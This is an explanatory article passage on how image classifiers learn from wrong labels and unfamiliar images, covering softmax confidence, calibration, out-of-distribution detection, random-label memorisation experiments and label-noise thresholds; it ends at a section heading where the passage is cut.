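# How image classifiers learn from wrong labels and unrelated images, and why they do not notice their own errors

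## How does an image classifier learn from labels, and what is its confidence?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. For more than a decade, the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing rules for telling cats from dogs, people collect pictures, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The procedure has only the pictures and labels to learn from, and some of the labels are wrong. After training, users also submit pictures that show none of the classes on the list. It would be useful if the network could signal a problem in both situations. Whether it can depends on how it learns and how it turns a picture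 into an answer.

### The labelled set

Much of the research relies on two collections of pictures, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The binary version uses one byte for each image's label, a number from 0 to 9, and 3,072 bytes for its pixel values. The class names are in a separate text file, so a network that trains on CIFAR-10 never receives the word "cat". If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" in that file, training would not change, but images classified as cats would be given the name "dog".

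ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. Each picture has one label, even if it shows several things. The organisers gathered candidate pictures through search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture contained the object. Harder classes needed more votes. It might take five workers to confirm a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm a cat.

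The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, or about 0.3%. But they were checking their own work, and the question they had asked the workers was lenient, since a photograph of a dog beside a car could be labelled correctly as either "dog" or "car". Cheaper labels are wrong much more often. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

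### From pixels to probabilities

The network is a mathematical function that takes pixel values and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The simplest version multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, once for each class. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 3,072 pixel values per image, that takes 30,720 weights and ten constants, or 30,730 adjustable numbers. Deep networks have many more layers between the pixels and the scores, but they also return ten scores for CIFAR-10.

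A score can be any number, positive or negative. To get something that behaves like a probability, the network applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The class with the highest score gets the highest probability and is the network's answer. Its probability is the network's confidence, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) and most later work define it.

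Training needs a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class:

loss = −log p(labelled class)

The loss is zero if that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The classifier learns by gradient descent, which draws a small random batch of training pictures, calculates how their average loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this through the whole training set, usually many times.

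For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each score has a very short form:

∂loss/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here y is a one-hot list, with a 1 in the place of the labelled class and a 0 everywhere else. The 1 marks the class that somebody wrote down, although the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains this slope as the difference between the model's probability and "what actually happened". The derivation of the short form in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) requires only that the entries of y add up to one, so it holds even when the label is wrong.

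### One step with a wrong label

For example, a network with three classes, cat, dog and frog in that order, might give a photograph of a cat the scores (4, 1, 0). The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3. Softmax divides each by this sum to get the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network correctly answers "cat", with a confidence of 0.936.

If the label is class 1, cat, the loss is −log 0.936 = 0.07 and there is hardly anything to adjust. Now suppose that a tired annotator clicked on class 2, dog. The loss becomes −log 0.047 = 3.07, and the gradient on the scores is (0.936, −0.953, 0.017). Descent moves against the gradient, so the step pulls the cat score down and pushes the dog score up. The table shows what one step does if it acts directly on the scores with a step size of 1. (Real training changes the weights, typically in much smaller steps,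 and the scores follow.)

| Label on the cat photograph | Loss | Gradient on the scores | Probabilities after one step (cat, dog, frog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.07 | (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) | 0.942, 0.042, 0.016 |
| Dog | 3.07 | (0.936, −0.953, 0.017) | 0.727, 0.240, 0.033 |
| Frog | 4.07 | (0.936, 0.047, −0.983) | 0.803, 0.097, 0.100 |

A second training step with the label "dog" changes the probabilities to 0.39, 0.57 and 0.04, so the network now classifies the picture, which it had classified correctly before, as "dog".

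The procedure treats the label as correct. The push on the labelled class always equals one minus the probability that the network gives it. Here that is 0.064 for the right label and 0.953 for "dog", about fifteen times as much. So the less probability the network gives a label, the harder the step pushes it towards that label. The formula has no term for the chance that the label is wrong, which a person who was 94% sure of seeing a cat would at least consider.

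When the labels are right, it makes sense for the pictures that the network gets badly wrong to change it the most, because it has the most to learn from them. But a false label produces the same numbers as a surprising true one. If the photograph had shown an odd-looking dog that the network scored as a cat, the loss would also have been 3.07 and the step would have been the same. Song and colleagues write the training step for a dataset with wrong labels as the standard procedure, with the possibly false label in place of the true one.

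The network uses the same weights for all pictures, so a training step for one picture also changes the scores of the others. An untrained network that scores the three classes equally gives each a probability of one third, so every label, right or wrong, pushes on the scores with the same strength of two thirds. The right labels should then outweigh the wrong ones if they are in the majority and agree. Later, once the network classifies most of the rightly labelled pictures correctly, their labels hardly push at all, while the wrong labels push at nearly full strength. The formula alone is not enough to predict how a full training run ends.

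### The test set

The aim of training is generalisation, which means classifying new pictures from the same source correctly. A low loss on the training pictures does not guarantee this. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares two students who prepare for an exam with old papers. One memorises every past answer, and the other learns patterns that give the right answer nine times in ten. The first student does better if the exam repeats old questions, because she gets a perfect score, but she may be unable to answer new ones. The second student can use the patterns on new questions too.

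Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set that plays no part in training. The ImageNet organisers kept the test labels secret, so competitors had to submit their answers for scoring. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's five most probable classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

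Training error cannot replace this measurement. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that a model flexible enough to fit any labels can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new data, and deep networks can fit even random labels. But the test set estimates the error on new pictures only if they come from the same source as the training pictures. Its labels also come from annotators, so if they labeled every pony "dog" in both sets, a network that did the same would be scored as correct.

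### No label after training, and no class for "none of these"

After training, the weights stay fixed, whether the network's answers are right or wrong. When a user submits a photograph, the network computes its scores and the softmax converts them into ten probabilities. The photograph has no label, so there is no loss to compute and no error signal.

The ten probabilities must also add up to one. According to Krizhevsky's page, the class "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A photograph of a pickup therefore belongs to none of the ten classes, but a CIFAR-10 network must still divide the whole probability among them. It cannot output "none of these" unless its developers add a class for that and find pictures to fill it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to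 the closed-world assumption that every future picture will come from the same distribution as the training set. Its example is a food classifier that should reject the selfies its users upload but will classify them as dishes.

Confidence can drop on a strange picture. Its lowest possible value, reached when all the scores tie, is 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand. But two properties of softmax make a near-tie less likely than one would think. First, softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The scores (4, 1, 0) and (−6, −9, −10) give the same three probabilities, so if a strange picture got low scores for every class, which might have served as a warning, the probabilities would not show it. Second, the exponential magnifies gaps. Doubling (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution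 Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that this fast growth is why small changes in the scores can shift the probabilities so much, and notes that softmax seldom returns an even spread for unfamiliar inputs. Confidence may still be useful on strange pictures, but softmax can easily produce a high value.

### Kinds of label noise and kinds of unfamiliar image

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Researchers distinguish three kinds of label noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

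- **Uniform noise** (also called symmetric) hits every class alike, and a false label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. At a noise rate of 40% on CIFAR-10, a dog keeps its label with probability 0.6 and becomes each of the other nine classes with probability 0.044.
- **Class-dependent noise** (asymmetric) follows the true class. In the example of Song and colleagues, an annotator is more likely to take a dog for a cat than for a fish.
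- **Image-dependent noise** varies with the individual picture as well, so that a blurred dog in poor light goes wrong more often than a sharp one.

Uniform and class-dependent noise are easy to create. An experimenter flips labels in a clean dataset according to a table of probabilities, and so knows exactly which labels are false. Human mistakes look more like image-dependent noise. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) says that class-dependent noise is unrealistic and is still used because it is simple. The survey also notes that one artificial version of image-dependent noise, which takes its false labels from another network's prediction errors, imitates the mistakes of networks rather than those of people. A result obtained with uniform noise may therefore be a poor guide to what happens with a dataset labelled by people.

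Images, like labels, can violate the assumptions of the training procedure. An in-distribution image comes from the same source and the same classes as the training set, as each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images does. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the image shows something outside the list of classes, like the pickup truck, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong. In a covariate shift, the class is on the list but its appearance has changed, as in a pencil sketch of a cat, and the classifier can still be right. Work on OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift, and from here on "OOD" refers to that case unless otherwise stated.

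### Calibration and AUROC

Two measurements of a confidence score come up constantly, and they answer different questions.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the example that of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the expected calibration error is 0.06.

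In theory, training should produce some calibration, because the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels given the picture. Those probabilities include labeling errors, so if annotators randomly call one cat in five a dog, the ideal output for a cat is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. But a real training set is finite and usually has one label per picture. The loss on a picture reaches zero only when the network gives its label a probability of exactly one, which would take infinite scores. So even after the network matches every training label, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. The balance between these effects has to be measured, and the findings vary. Guo and colleagues found the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some later families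 both accurate and well calibrated.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of another, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.50. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose this measure over plain accuracy because the groups are often very unequal in size. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a detector that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

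A confidence score can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A classifier that reports 0.8 for every picture and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. A classifier that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is miscalibrated because the answers scored 0.98 are all wrong.

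### Three meanings of "noticing an error"

For a classifier, "noticing" an error can only mean that some number computed from the network differs between cases with the error and cases without it. Which cases to compare depends on the kind of error, and there are at least three kinds.

The first is doubting a training label, where the two groups are training pictures with true labels and training pictures with false ones. The label can be compared with the output, so the loss is an obvious score to try. In the worked example, the loss was 0.07 for the right label and 3.07 for the false label "dog". But training is designed to lower the loss, even on false labels, and after two steps the loss on "dog" had fallen to 0.56.

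Recognising an unfamiliar image is a separate task. After training, the network must distinguish in-distribution images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones without labels. A CIFAR-10 network would succeed if it reliably gave pickup trucks, which are OOD, lower scores than the cars and big trucks in the test set.

Another task is detecting a classifier's errors, which means separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar images, although they used the classifier's confidence as the score for both.

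In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticize much of the work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for aiming to catch a classifier's mistakes but then testing whether a method can detect outliers. They give the example of a classifier for apes and bears. It may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from the training set, in which case flagging the image would be a false alarm. It may also label an ordinary ape as a bear, and an outlier detector that doesn't flag the image is scored as correct because the image is not an outlier. For a picture of a meerkat or a house number, detecting outliers and detecting mistakes are the same task, since every label the classifier can give is wrong.

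Once the network has fully learned a false label, the error may not show up in the loss, the familiarity of the picture or the confidence. Suppose training on the cat photograph continues until the network answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.99. The loss on the false label is then 0.01, lower than the loss on the true label was at the start. The picture is familiar because it comes from the training set, and the confidence is higher than it was when the answer was right.

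## What happens when every training label is random?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture a class drawn at random, so that no rule connected the pictures with the classes, and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. The networks learned nearly all of the random labels, although the researchers had expected training to stall or at least slow down a lot. On new pictures, the networks did no better than guessing.

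### Six versions of one dataset

The design comes from randomisation tests in statistics, where a researcher deliberately destroys a relationship in the data and repeats the analysis to see what changes. Zhang and colleagues compared these versions of CIFAR-10:

- the original pictures with their true labels;
- partly corrupted labels, where each picture has a probability p of getting a class drawn uniformly at random instead of its own label;
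- random labels for all the pictures;
- shuffled pixels, with one random rearrangement applied to every training and test picture;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each picture;
- Gaussian noise, where random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original pixels replace the pictures altogether.

With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten. So about 45,000 of the 50,000 training labels were false in the fully random version, and replacing each label with a random one with probability 0.5 gives a noise rate of 45%.

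The experimenters drew the random labels once and kept them fixed throughout training. They used the same training settings as for the true labels, including the step size and the schedule for reducing it. They also switched off regularisation, the measures meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. The relevant measures here are weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training; and data augmentation, which shows the network altered copies of each picture.

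The experiments on CIFAR-10 used convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The convolutional networks, small versions of the well-known Inception and AlexNet designs, slide small filters across the picture. The MLPs connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer, so nothing in their design reflects which pixels are neighbours.

| Network, without regularisation | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
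|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but the labels stayed the same on every pass, so the network began to fit them after several passes and then converged quickly. Networks also fitted the noise images, and started sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do, which would make it easier for the network to fit arbitrary labels to them.

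ImageNet has far more pictures and classes, so its random labels are much harder to memorise. The larger Inception V3 network still fitted 95.20% of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network reached 99.53% accuracy on the training set and 59.80% on the test set. The experimenters had not tuned the settings for the random labels, and they thought that some tuning might have brought the fit to 100%.

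On the partly corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error climbed steadily towards the 90% of a guesser. So a network can pick up a rule from the labels that still follow one and memorise the others as well. (It tends to learn the rule first.)

Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the larger MLP still fitted all the random labels, and the smaller MLP fitted 99.21%. Inception also reached 99.28% when the experimenters randomly flipped and rotated the pictures, although they had to change a decay setting and train for longer. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18%. Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay, which Zhang and colleagues report without explaining.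 That failure would have warned someone training AlexNet that something was wrong, but weight decay produced no such warning in the other networks.

AlexNet and the MLPs, trained without regularisation, reached a loss of practically zero on their random labels. They must therefore have assigned a probability close to one to tens of thousands of false labels.

### A network that fits any labels

These networks did not need to find an accidental pattern in the random labels to fit them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that comes to 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

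The network in the proof computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

We first choose the d numbers in a so that a·x, the weighted sum of the input values, is different for every training input. Each picture then has its own number, and we can sort the pictures by these numbers. Next, we choose thresholds b₁ to bₙ so that exactly one threshold lies just before each picture's number. A unit outputs zero up to its threshold and rises in a straight line after it, so the first picture activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. Each new picture therefore brings in exactly one new weight, which lets us find the n weights wⱼ one at a time.

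In one example, the three inputs are already single numbers (1, 2 and 3), the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1.

- At x = 1 only the first unit is active, with the value 0.5. So 0.5w₁ = 1, and w₁ = 2.
- At x = 2 the first two units have the values 1.5 and 0.5. So 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, and w₂ = −6.
- At x = 3 the values are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. So 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, and w₃ = 10.

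The function fits all three points exactly, and the same steps could fit any other three targets exactly. Between the points, however, its output can fall outside the range of the targets. At x = 2.5 the first two units have the values 2 and 1 and the third is zero, so the output is 2 × 2 − 6 × 1 = −2, although every target was 0 or 1. The function can be wrong between the points even when the targets are all the same. If all three are 1, the same steps give the weights 2, −4 and 4, and the output at 2.5 is 0 instead of 1.

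This proof shows that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent does not build networks in this way, so the proof alone does not show whether training ever finds such weights. In the experiments, training did find them for several standard designs.

### What happens to Rademacher complexity

Before these experiments, the usual explanation of generalisation went through capacity. If a class of functions is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, then fitting the real labels well is evidence of having found a real rule. Rademacher complexity is one way to measure this flexibility. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define it for functions h from a class H that answer +1 or −1 on N inputs:

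R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For one draw of labels, the sum is the number of labels a function matches minus the number it mismatches, and the maximum is the value for the function that matches best. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since a class may have no single best function. E is the average over all possible draws. The complexity is 0 for a class with a single function, because that function matches half of the labels on average, and 1 for a class that can match every possible list of labels.

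Simple classes of functions have low complexity by this measure. Jakubovitz and colleagues show that for linear functions whose weights have a length of at most α, on N inputs of length at most β, the complexity is at most αβ/√N. If αβ is 10, this bound is 0.1 for 10,000 inputs and 0.05 for 40,000.

A standard theorem turns the complexity into a guarantee about new data. In the two-class version, which Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

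true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2N)

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. A classifier with no training errors, from a class with complexity 0.05, would be wrong on at most 6.8% of new examples. But if the class can fit random labels perfectly, its complexity is 1 and the guaranteed limit is 101.8%, which holds for every classifier because no error rate can exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes rather than two, but they say the same observations hold for two-class problems.

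The same argument applies to any bound that does not depend on the labels. After training on random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%, so any valid bound on the gap between the two must be at least about 90 points. Such a bound must be just as large for the network trained on true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way (three, for straight lines in a plane), fail for this reason. So do bounds based on uniform stability, a measure of how much a training procedure's result can change when one example is replaced, because its definition does not depend on the labels either.

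Training is not limited to a small, simple part of what the network could represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if it were, the training error on random labels would have stayed high, which it did not. They add that the old theorems remain correct. A class of functions that is too flexible loses the guarantee of generalising, but it may still generalise.

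### Why the same networks generalise from true labels

The small Inception network had enough capacity to memorise 50,000 random labels, yet when trained on true labels it classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly. The experiment therefore ruled out limited capacity as the reason for the network's accuracy on new pictures, but left that accuracy unexplained.

Regularisation explains only part of why these networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, weight decay and random cropping together raised the test accuracy of that network from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the difference was much larger, with all the regularisation measures together raising accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. But with a thousand classes to choose from, a network that reaches 59.80% without regularisation has clearly generalised.

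According to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), research then turned from capacity to the implicit biases of the training process. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent is more likely to reach some than others. For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on a single example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit this example exactly, but for a new input (1, 0) they give 1, 2 and 5. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so if both weights start at zero, they stay equal and training ends at (1, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest norm, which is the distance from (0, 0) to the weights.

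Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for larger linear models, and that minimum-norm solutions can generalise well. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one such solution fitted every training label and had a test error of 1.2%. But the norm is a poor predictor of test error. After they preprocessed the digits with a standard image filter, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Deep networks are also not linear, so even a complete account of linear models would not fully explain why deep networks generalise.

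Other researchers have sought bounds that depend on the trained network as well as on the class it comes from. Some use the norm of the weights together with the margin, which is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. These bounds can in principle differ between networks trained on true and random labels, so the experiment does not rule them out directly. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, in practice, they are typically too loose to be informative for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise notes that a bound can be valid for such networks and still be numerically loose.

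Bounds based on compression do better, and some give upper limits below 100% on the error rates of real networks. These bounds come from PAC-Bayes theory, in which one fixes a preference among networks before seeing the data, and the bound gets looser the further training ends up from that preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

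This phenomenon is called benign interpolation, where interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. In the textbook account, test error falls and then rises as a model gets more flexible. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues found that for several kinds of model it falls again once the model is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example, a pattern they named double descent. Wrong labels make the problem for the older theory especially clear. Suppose that even the best possible classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels because they are wrong. A network that fits all its training labels has zero training error but at least 20% error on new labels from the same source, and more data cannot close that gap. One proposed explanation, worked out for simpler models, is that the learned function consists of a smooth part that makes the predictions and narrow spikes that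 fit the noisy examples and do little harm elsewhere.

Most of these proposals amount to the claim that training prefers simple functions and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the second part lacks an argument. Classical theory had theorems connecting the simplicity of a whole class of functions with generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which also depends on the language used to describe it. The missing argument would have to explain why simple functions should be the right ones for photographs. They discuss a proposal by Batterman and Woodward (2025) that natural images have particular statistical regularities which deep networks are well suited to exploit. This seems to be the right kind of explanation, since random labels destroy the connection between images and classes without changing the network.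 But it is specific to natural images, whereas the theory it replaces was meant to hold for any data.

### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels carry no information about the pictures, but a network trained on them still learns some of the pictures' structure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a VGG16 convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 different pictures with either real or new random labels. In both cases, it learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained when the experimenters scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round. With real labels, though, its final test accuracy was lower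 than that of the network trained from scratch.

Maennel and colleagues' explanation concerns the filters in the first layer. Small patches of natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, and the principal components are these directions, ordered by how much the patches vary along them. The researchers prove that after training on random labels, the first-layer weights, taken together, vary along the same directions as the data. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. In experiments with real images, the researchers found approximately the same alignment.

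To check that this accounts for the faster learning, they replaced the trained filters of a simple network with random ones that had the same pattern of variation. This recovered almost all of the benefit. They could also compute starting weights directly from the pictures, without labels. In a network with three convolutional layers, computing the starting weights for all three this way raised the test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%, and after 1,000 steps from 53% to 56%.

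The later layers can have the opposite effect. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, training on the first task slowed training on the second. Many units in the later layers had specialised on the first task, and they stopped responding to most pictures as soon as the second task began. Wider layers reduced the problem.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another internal difference between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones. It concerns the rank of a layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions that its weights use. Inner layers had a low rank after training on true labels and a much higher one after training on random labels. Neighbouring layers also became aligned with each other in both cases, but with random labels the alignment vanished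 with further training. Someone who inspected the weights might use these signs, but they come from comparing two runs of the same network, and a user who has only bad labels has no good run to compare with.

### Random labels as a measuring instrument

Training a whole network on random labels shows how much it could memorise, but not how much it does memorise when the labels are true. To measure that, Becker and colleagues labelled each ImageNet training picture with both its real class and a random number from 1 to 100,000. They trained a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on the real classes as usual. A second output layer, which they call a random label prediction head, learned to predict the random numbers from the same internal features. The random labels changed only this head's weights, so the rest of the network learned nothing from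 them.

By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, where guessing would get one in 100,000. The features the network had learned for telling classes apart were thus specific enough to identify most individual training pictures. A head attached after the first layer recovered almost none of the random labels, while heads on later layers recovered many. A head on an untrained network also failed, so the ability came from the training on real classes and not from the head alone.

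Becker and colleagues treat the head's accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, but the estimate is loose. Rademacher complexity is defined by the best match to random labels that any function in the class can achieve, whereas here only one layer is trained to match them while the rest of the network is trained on another task. The estimate also depends on the number of random labels, because a head with more outputs has more weights. It is more useful for comparisons, and dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) all lowered it, as expected of a measure of capacity.

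They then used the head to discourage memorisation, by penalising the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, the penalty suppressed memorisation just as well but lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suspect the results differ because the training pictures cover each class more densely in ImageNet. If only one picture shows a rare kind of dog, remembering that picture may be the only way to recognise the next one. In line with this, the penalty stopped helping on ImageNet when they trained on small fractions of it, and it helped substantially when they added false labels. The head's accuracy therefore can't by itself reveal bad labels, because a network also memorises when its labels are correct, and this sometimes improves its test accuracy.

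### Held-out pictures

*Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) concludes from the random-label experiment that a network's training performance can be uninformative about its performance on new pictures. The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels, so neither the network nor its user could have used that figure to detect the random labels. Training started more slowly with random labels, but this is a weak clue because a difficult, correctly labelled dataset may also take longer to fit. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an updated version of the paper that reported the experiment, presents it as a framework for testing proposed measures of generalisation, and training accuracy fails that test.

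The difference shows up in accuracy on pictures the network has not trained on, which is 85.75% after training on correct labels and 9.78% after training on random ones. This measurement is only useful if the labels on those pictures are correct. If a user sets aside part of a randomly labelled dataset as a test set, accuracy on it will be close to 10%, which reveals that something is wrong. But a good network would also score about 10% against random test labels, so the user could not tell whether the training labels or only the test labels were bad.

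A user can get some of this information without labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorised the same random labels agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones. It also cites earlier work in which the disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracked their error on new data. A user could train two networks and compare their answers on unlabelled photographs. Widespread disagreement would be a good reason to distrust both, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because if the same annotators had labelled every pony a dog for both networks, both could learn that error and agree on it.

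## What happens when only some of the labels are wrong?

When only some of the labels are wrong, the right ones still connect the pictures with their classes. A network can often learn this connection even if more than half of the labels contradict it, depending on how the errors are distributed. If training continues long enough, the network usually learns the wrong labels too.

### When the right label is still the most common

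Suppose someone replaces 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with labels drawn uniformly at random from the ten classes. Then 40% of the dog photographs keep their label, and another 6% get it back by chance, since one new label in ten is "dog". So 46% of the dog photographs are labelled "dog", and 6% have each of the other nine labels. Overall, 54% of the labels are wrong, but "dog" is still almost eight times as common among the dog photographs as any other label.

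A network that learned these proportions, as the loss favors, would classify every dog correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.46.

More generally, with K classes and uniform noise at a rate of ρ, the right label stays the most common as long as

1 − ρ > ρ / (K − 1), which is the same as ρ < (K − 1) / K

For ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the amount of training data grows, without any correction for the noise. Above the limit, the right label becomes the least common one. If every label is wrong, a picture of a dog can have any label except "dog", so a network trained on these labels learns to avoid the right answer. A network trained on handwritten digits with only wrong labels classified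 0.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The limit is much lower when the errors concentrate on one wrong class. If annotators label 40% of the dogs "cat" and make no other mistakes, "dog" is still the most common label for dogs. At 55%, "cat" becomes the most common, and a network that has learned the proportions classifies every dog as a cat. More data with the same errors would not help, because the network has learned its labels correctly. When the errors are spread over several classes, the network's answer becomes wrong as soon as one wrong label is more common than the right one, which can happen before that label reaches 50%.

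A wrong label can also be the most common one within a group of pictures, even when the overall error rate is acceptable. Suppose a quarter of the dog photographs are blurred, and annotators label 60% of the blurred dogs and 5% of the sharp ones as cats. Fewer than 19% of all the dog labels are wrong, but a network that can tell blurred pictures from sharp ones should learn to label blurred dogs as cats.

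### The pattern first, the exceptions later

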